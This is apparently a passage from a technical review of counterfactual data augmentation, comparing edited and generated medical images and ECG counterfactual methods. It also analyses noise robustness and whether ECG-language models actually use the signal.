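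| FPN-MIL | 73.1 → 75.0 | 80.2 → 78.6 | 84.1 → 84.0 | 73.2 → 74.5 |

ConvNeXt's recall (sensitivity) rose by 4.6 points, the largest gain, but its specificity fell by 4.4. If the test set of 4,000 has the same proportion of abnormal mammograms as the training set, ConvNeXt found about 60 more abnormal mammograms and raised about 120 more false alarms. Its AUC, which does not depend on the decision threshold, barely changed.

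Most of ConvNeXt's gain therefore came from flagging more images of every kind, which a developer can do by lowering the threshold. The last column compares the classifiers at equal specificity and gives a fairer estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 points. Garcia and colleagues report no margins of error for these differences.

The class weights may explain the shift. Garcia and colleagues weighted abnormal images more heavily to balance the classes, and they recalculated the weight after adding the copies. The copies increased the number of healthy images by 13%, so each abnormal image then counted about 13% more relative to each real healthy one. Adding 1,410 ordinary healthy mammograms instead would show how much of the result comes from the reweighting and how much from the edits.

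The mammograms whose lesions were filled in are all labelled healthy, so any trace of the filling-in becomes a spurious feature. A classifier could learn to detect that trace instead of the absence of a lesion. Filling in a lesion-free area of some abnormal mammograms, while keeping their abnormal label, would remove this shortcut.

### Edited X-rays or newly generated ones?

A generative model can also create an image from scratch instead of editing a real one. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* compared the two approaches on chest X-rays with and without pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and found that edited images were more realistic and new ones more varied.

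The researchers selected training images so that sex predicted the disease. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They then added one synthetic image per real one, in proportions that cancelled the bias, and tested on unbiased data. They repeated this while hiding most of the labels. The table gives the AUC, averaged over bias levels of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, for the version of the generator that follows a diagram of cause and effect:

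| Images with labels | No augmentation (%) | Edited images (%) | New images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 79.1 | 81.0 |

Both kinds of image helped more when labels were scarce. Edited images did slightly better than new images with full labels, but new images did better by a larger margin when 5% or fewer of the images had labels. Both columns used the same number of synthetic images, so the difference comes from the images' content. However, the comparison with no augmentation doesn't control for training set size.

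Classification also improved on a different collection of chest X-rays. When 10% of the training images had labels, the AUC rose from 87.3% to 89.7% with edited images and to 89.2% with new ones.

### Realism and unintended changes

To gauge how convincing the edits are, Garcia and colleagues had a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rate 70 filled-in mammograms and 30 real healthy ones without knowing which were which. The filled-in ones scored slightly lower for realism, but both groups often got only 2 or 3 out of 5, partly because the real images were of poor quality. In a second study with six radiologists, large lesions were harder to replace convincingly than small ones.

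Realistic edits can still be useless for training. Bender, Delzer and colleagues replaced their editing program with three older ones that also use diffusion models. On tissue slides, one of these left the classifier's accuracy at 55.3%, and the other two lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%. One of the two that lowered accuracy, DiME, had changed the prediction for 93% of the tissue images in the earlier study by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, whose own program changed it for 53%. As with language models that edit text, a high rate of changed predictions does not indicate good training data.

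Edits can also change more than intended. In the chest X-ray study, one version of the generator modeled the correlation between age and effusion but not which influences the other. When it added or removed an effusion, the patient's apparent age was off by an average of 9.7 years. The version with a causal diagram, in which age affects effusion but not the reverse, was off by 3.8 years. Even that version wrongly changed the effusion in about 30% of edits meant to change only lung size.

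A causal diagram helps only if it is correct. When the researchers reversed the diagram's arrows in an experiment with coloured digits, the causal version did as badly as the worse of the two alternatives on every measure.

### When the generator learns the same bias

The diffusion model usually learns from the same biased images as the classifier. If nearly every blond person in those images is a woman, the diffusion model may generate blond men less reliably.

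At the chest X-ray study's most extreme bias level, 1, every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. Without augmentation, the classifier's AUC was 50.3%, about the same as guessing. The causal version raised it only to 52.7% with edited images and 51.8% with new ones. The signs of disease and sex could not be told apart in such data, so the generator could not vary one without the other.

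Bender, Delzer and colleagues' method still worked when the spurious feature predicted the label perfectly. The judge explains part of the difference, because it supplies knowledge that the data lacks. The tasks, Squares and smiles with a watermark, were also easier because the spurious feature occupies different pixels from the real one. A program can therefore change the background or the watermark without altering the square or the mouth. Sex affects much of a chest X-ray, including the area where an effusion appears, and a judge can only label images that the generator can produce.

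## What is known about time series beyond the first heart-signal experiment?

Researchers have developed many ways of making counterfactual signals, but they use them mostly to explain a classifier's predictions, not to retrain it. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) reviews more than twenty such methods. As in other research on explanations, "counterfactual" here means a small edit that changes the prediction, whether or not the correct label also changes.

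### Why signals are hard to edit

Replacing only "dull" with "gripping" in a film review still gives a normal sentence. A single reading in a signal depends more on the readings around it. In the 2024 heart study, neighbouring readings were a millisecond apart and usually close in value, so sharply raising just one would look like an equipment fault.

An edit may also require changes later in the signal. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) give the example of an app that advises a person with diabetes to eat fewer carbohydrates at a certain time. Eating fewer carbohydrates would affect blood glucose for some time afterwards, so a counterfactual that lowers one reading and keeps the rest is unrealistic. They suggest changing the series at one point, modelling the effect on everything that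 follows, and only then checking the prediction. If a signal has several channels, an edit to one also has to agree with the others. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, has 12 leads that record the same heart from different angles.

The usual measures of edit size miss much of how an edit changes a signal. In a signal of 100 readings, raising one reading by 1 adds a spike, while raising every reading by 0.1 shifts the whole signal slightly. Both edits are the same size by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.

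People who can label the result are also hard to find. Kaushik and colleagues could pay crowd workers to check whether a review had become positive, but judging whether an edited ECG still shows a heart attack takes a specialist. Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, consulted three cardiology experts about their edited ECGs. The experts rated how readable and clear the displays were, which does not establish that the new diagnoses were correct.

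### Copying a segment from a real signal

One way to keep an edit realistic is to take the new material from a real recording. Native Guide, a method from 2021, does this in four steps:

1. It finds the nearest signal that belongs to another class.
2. It uses importance scores from the classifier to find the part of the signal that matters most for the prediction.
3. It replaces that part of the original with the matching part of the neighbour.
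4. It checks the prediction and, if that has not changed, replaces more.

Schlegel and Seidl illustrate the result with a recording from a car sensor. Native Guide might replace an oscillation around reading 100 with one from the other class and leave the rest of the recording unchanged.

Copying a realistic segment from one heart recording into another may still produce an unrealistic signal. If the recordings start at different points in the beat, the same positions may hold a sharp peak in one and a resting phase in the other, so copying could remove a heartbeat or add an extra one. Mozolewski and colleagues deal with this by aligning the R-peaks, the tall spikes in each heartbeat, before combining the signals. Their program groups similar ECGs within each class in advance and keeps the most central one from each group as a prototype. To edit a new ECG, it aligns and scales a prototype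 from another class and copies in the parts that influence the classifier's prediction.

The edits replaced 78% of the signal on average, whereas text edits usually change only a few words. Overall, 81.3% of the counterfactuals were valid, meaning that the classifier predicted the intended class. The rate was 98.9% for heart attacks but only 13.2% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. If a developer gave every edited ECG its intended label without checking, most of the hypertrophy examples would have a label that differed from the prediction of the very classifier used to make them.

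### Optimising a small change

The other common approach changes the readings directly. The program starts with a copy of the signal, calculates how a small change to each reading would affect the classifier's output, adjusts the readings slightly, and repeats this until the prediction changes. Let x be the original, x′ the edited signal, c the target class and δₜ = x′ₜ − xₜ the change at time t. A simple version of the loss is

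L(x′) = −log p(c | x′) + λ Σ δₜ² + μ Σ (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)².

The first term rewards a prediction of the target class, and the second keeps the edit small. The third is one form of smoothness penalty, which discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring changes. Raising a single reading by 1 makes the last sum 2. Also raising its two neighbours by 0.5 makes the change more gradual and reduces the sum to 1.

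Raising every reading by the same amount is a perfectly smooth edit, so smoothness does not keep an edit local. In Schlegel and Seidl's car-sensor example, an optimiser changes the prediction by moving nearly the whole signal slightly downwards. They report that unconstrained optimisation can change more than 70% of the readings, while methods that evolve a population of candidate edits may change as few as 10%. These evolutionary methods can take minutes or hours per signal. Some newer optimisers, such as Glacier, restrict where changes may occur or search in a compressed representation learned from real signals.

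A slight downward shift probably doesn't change what is happening in the engine, so the old label is likely still correct even though the prediction has changed. Copying from real signals makes this mismatch less likely but does not rule it out.

### Do the counterfactuals survive noise?

In December 2025, Chukwu and colleagues tested how easily small disturbances reverse the new predictions. They compared Native Guide with three other methods. CoMTE replaces whole channels with those of a similar recording from another class, AB-CF replaces the most informative segments, and TSEvo evolves candidates that balance several goals. The main test used ECG200, which contains single heartbeats in two classes, with 96 readings each.

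AB-CF failed to produce a valid counterfactual for 40 of 100 test signals, Native Guide for 28, and CoMTE and TSEvo for 10 each. Chukwu and colleagues then added random noise to the valid counterfactuals and their originals. The noise level was ε times the signal's standard deviation, with ε ranging from 0 to 1.2.

At ε = 0.2, the noise hardly affected the classifier's confidence on the originals but clearly changed its confidence on most methods' counterfactuals. At ε = 0.4, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from Native Guide and TSEvo kept their intended prediction, whereas the classifier was still right about more than 65% of the corresponding originals at ε = 1.2. AB-CF's counterfactuals also lost their intended predictions quickly, while CoMTE's did so gradually.

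Some fragility is to be expected, because a method that looks for the smallest sufficient change stops just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a little noise can push the signal back. Suppose the classifier is linear and its score is shifted by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A signal 2 units from the boundary would cross it about 2% of the time, and one 0.2 units away would cross it about 42% of the time.

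But this explanation cannot account for a survival rate below 40%. With a linear boundary, noise is equally likely to push a signal in either direction, so at least half of the counterfactuals should keep their new prediction. One possible reason for the lower rate is that the edits move signals into small pockets where the classifier makes an odd prediction, as adversarial examples do. Another is that noise biases this classifier towards one class. Chukwu and colleagues found that noise increased its confidence in class 1 for counterfactuals from Native Guide and TSEvo that targeted that class.

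A preference for class 1 could produce much of the gap. Suppose two thirds of the originals belong to class 1 and heavy noise makes the classifier always predict class 1. It would then classify 67% of the originals correctly. The counterfactuals have the opposite labels, so only 33% of them would keep their intended prediction, even if every edit were perfect.

CoMTE's results fit this account. ECG200 signals have one channel, so CoMTE replaces the entire signal with a real recording from the other class. These counterfactuals still withstood noise less well than the originals, which clumsy editing cannot explain. Separate survival rates for each class would show how much of the gap comes from the classifier's bias toward one class and how much from the edits.

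CoMTE's stability also has a drawback for data augmentation. If the replacement is already in the training set, adding it only duplicates an example. A useful edit has to differ from existing signals and produce more than a borderline change in prediction.

### Retraining on edited signals

Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS*, retrained a forecasting model, rather than a classifier, on edited signals. The model receives hourly electricity use over several days and predicts the last 24 hours of the week. Its average error across all the test series was 1.02 on a scale that compares a forecast with a simple repetition of earlier values.

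The forecasts were much worse for 13 unusual test series. In the ones the researchers examined, consumption suddenly jumped to a higher level, which rarely happened in the training data. They therefore edited every training series by choosing a random time between the fourth and sixth days and multiplying the average level by 2 to 5 from then on. The jump always came before or at the start of the forecast period, so the correct forecast rose with it. This resembles a label-changing edit, but the program can calculate the new correct forecast without human judgment.

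The table gives the forecasting errors on the 13 unusual series.

| Training data | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 6.49 | 34.2 |
| Edited series | 2.24 | 31.4 |
| Both | 2.82 | 32.0 |

The median fell by almost two thirds. Each original series had one edited version, so extra data cannot explain the improvement. Training on the original and edited series together used twice as much data and gave slightly worse results, perhaps because the model also had to learn the ordinary patterns.

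The mean barely moved because one series had an error of 364, which contributed 28 points to the original mean of 34.2. Consumption in the most extreme series was almost zero before the jump, and the edits did not reproduce that. As with text, training on one kind of change helped little on examples that differed in another way.

Kjærnli and colleagues designed the edit after looking at the test series it was meant to help with, so their result applies when a developer already knows what kind of change to expect. They also do not report how the retrained model performed on ordinary series, so it is unknown whether training only on jumps made it perform worse on them.

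### Raw signals, images or tokens?

The 2024 heart study suggested that signals written as tokens were more robust than images or raw time series, but its time-series models did not learn the task. In *Signal, Image, or Symbolic*, Han and colleagues compared the three forms in language models that receive an ECG and a question and write an answer. They used four encoders for the raw signals and three encoders trained on ordinary pictures for the images. An encoder is a network that converts an ECG into a representation the language model can read.

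The tokens differ from those used in 2024. The program rounds each reading to one of 26 levels, written as the letters a to z. It then repeatedly merges symbols that often appear next to each other into longer tokens, so a common waveform can become a single token.

Han and colleagues compared the best and second-best models on four datasets with five measures of answer quality, repeating each test with five random seeds. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Tokens did best in nine of these, the best signal encoder, MERL, in four, and two image encoders in one each.

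The margins were often modest. On a set of conversations about ECGs, the token model's answer matched the reference exactly 11.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the best alternative. The token model also received hundreds of tokens per ECG, while every other model had to represent the ECG with one, so its advantage may come from the number of tokens rather than the form of the input.

When Han and colleagues halved the maximum input length to 512 tokens, the exact-match rate of the model that read the signal as tokens fell to 2.5%, while the other models scored between 8.5% and 11.5%. By their description, the program always kept at least 500 signal tokens, which would leave at most 12 for text. The model may therefore have failed because it lost most of the question, rather than because tokens describe a signal poorly.

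They also tested all the models on ECGs, half of which they had slightly disturbed. They added random noise with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the signal's, and sometimes a slow wave as well. No score on any measure changed by more than 0.13 points, and some rose.

This result may reflect excellent robustness, or, as Han and colleagues suspected, the language models may have been making little use of the signal. The test cannot distinguish the two explanations because the noise was much weaker than in the ECG200 experiment, so a model that used the signal well could also have been unaffected.

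### Removing the signal altogether

A more revealing test is to remove the signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoder-Free ECG-Language Models* with a simple model called ELF. Instead of an encoder, ELF uses one linear layer, z = Wx + b, to turn the 15,000 readings of a five-second ECG into a single token.

In the January 2026 version of the paper, ELF answered 31.4% of questions correctly on PTB-XL ECG-QA. It scored 30.1% when trained and tested without any ECGs, so the signal added only 1.3 points. A model can score this well by learning which answers are common for each type of question. On another dataset, where ELF had been trained with signals, removing them only for the test lowered accuracy from 14.6% to 13.7%. Replacing the signals with zeros gave 14.0%.

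GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that received the ECG as an image, behaved differently. Its score on PTB-XL ECG-QA fell from 24.5% to 14.7% when the image showed only flat lines, so it evidently responded to the image. Han and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current ECG-language models make little meaningful use of the signal.

A revised version of the paper uses a different set of questions, adds a test that replaces the signal with random noise, and has ELF divide each ECG into patches that become 50 tokens instead of one.

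| Input during the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real ECG | 58.6 |
| No ECG | 39.9 |
| Zeros | 39.8 |
| Random noise | 37.8 |

This model's score fell by about 19 points or more without the signal, so the model was using the signal. The single-token version scored only 42.3% with real ECGs, not far above the patch version's score without them. Training settings also mattered. The patch version scored 40.3% when the researchers trained it with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) ten times smaller, which was the rate they had used in January. ELF's apparent neglect of the signal may therefore have come partly from its design and training, and not only from questions that are easy to guess.

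### Robustness or neglect?

A small drop in accuracy on noisy signals is evidence of robustness only if the model needs the signals to answer correctly. Let A be a model's accuracy on clean signals, N its accuracy on noisy signals, and T the accuracy of a similar model trained without signals. The signal contributes about A − T to accuracy, so the loss from noise, A − N, should be compared with that amount.

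In the January test on PTB-XL ECG-QA, A − T was 1.4 points, so noise that completely destroyed the signal might lower the score by only that much. If the revised model lost 1.4 points to noise, it would still keep more than 90% of the roughly 19 points that the signal seems to contribute. The 19-point estimate uses a model trained with signals and tested without them, because the revised results do not include a model trained on questions alone. A question-only model would be a better baseline, since zeros or a missing ECG can also lower a model's score simply because they differ from its training data.

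It is easier to detect when an ordinary signal classifier ignores the signal than when a model that also receives a question does. The classifier has no question to use, so if it ignores the signal, it can do no better than always giving the most common answer.

Researchers could test whether a model uses the ECG by replacing it with one from a patient who has a different diagnosis and keeping the question the same. This avoids giving the model an unnatural input. A model that uses the ECG should change its answer when the correct answer changes. If it also keeps its answer when light noise leaves the diagnosis intact, that stability is more likely to come from robustness than from failing to use the ECG.
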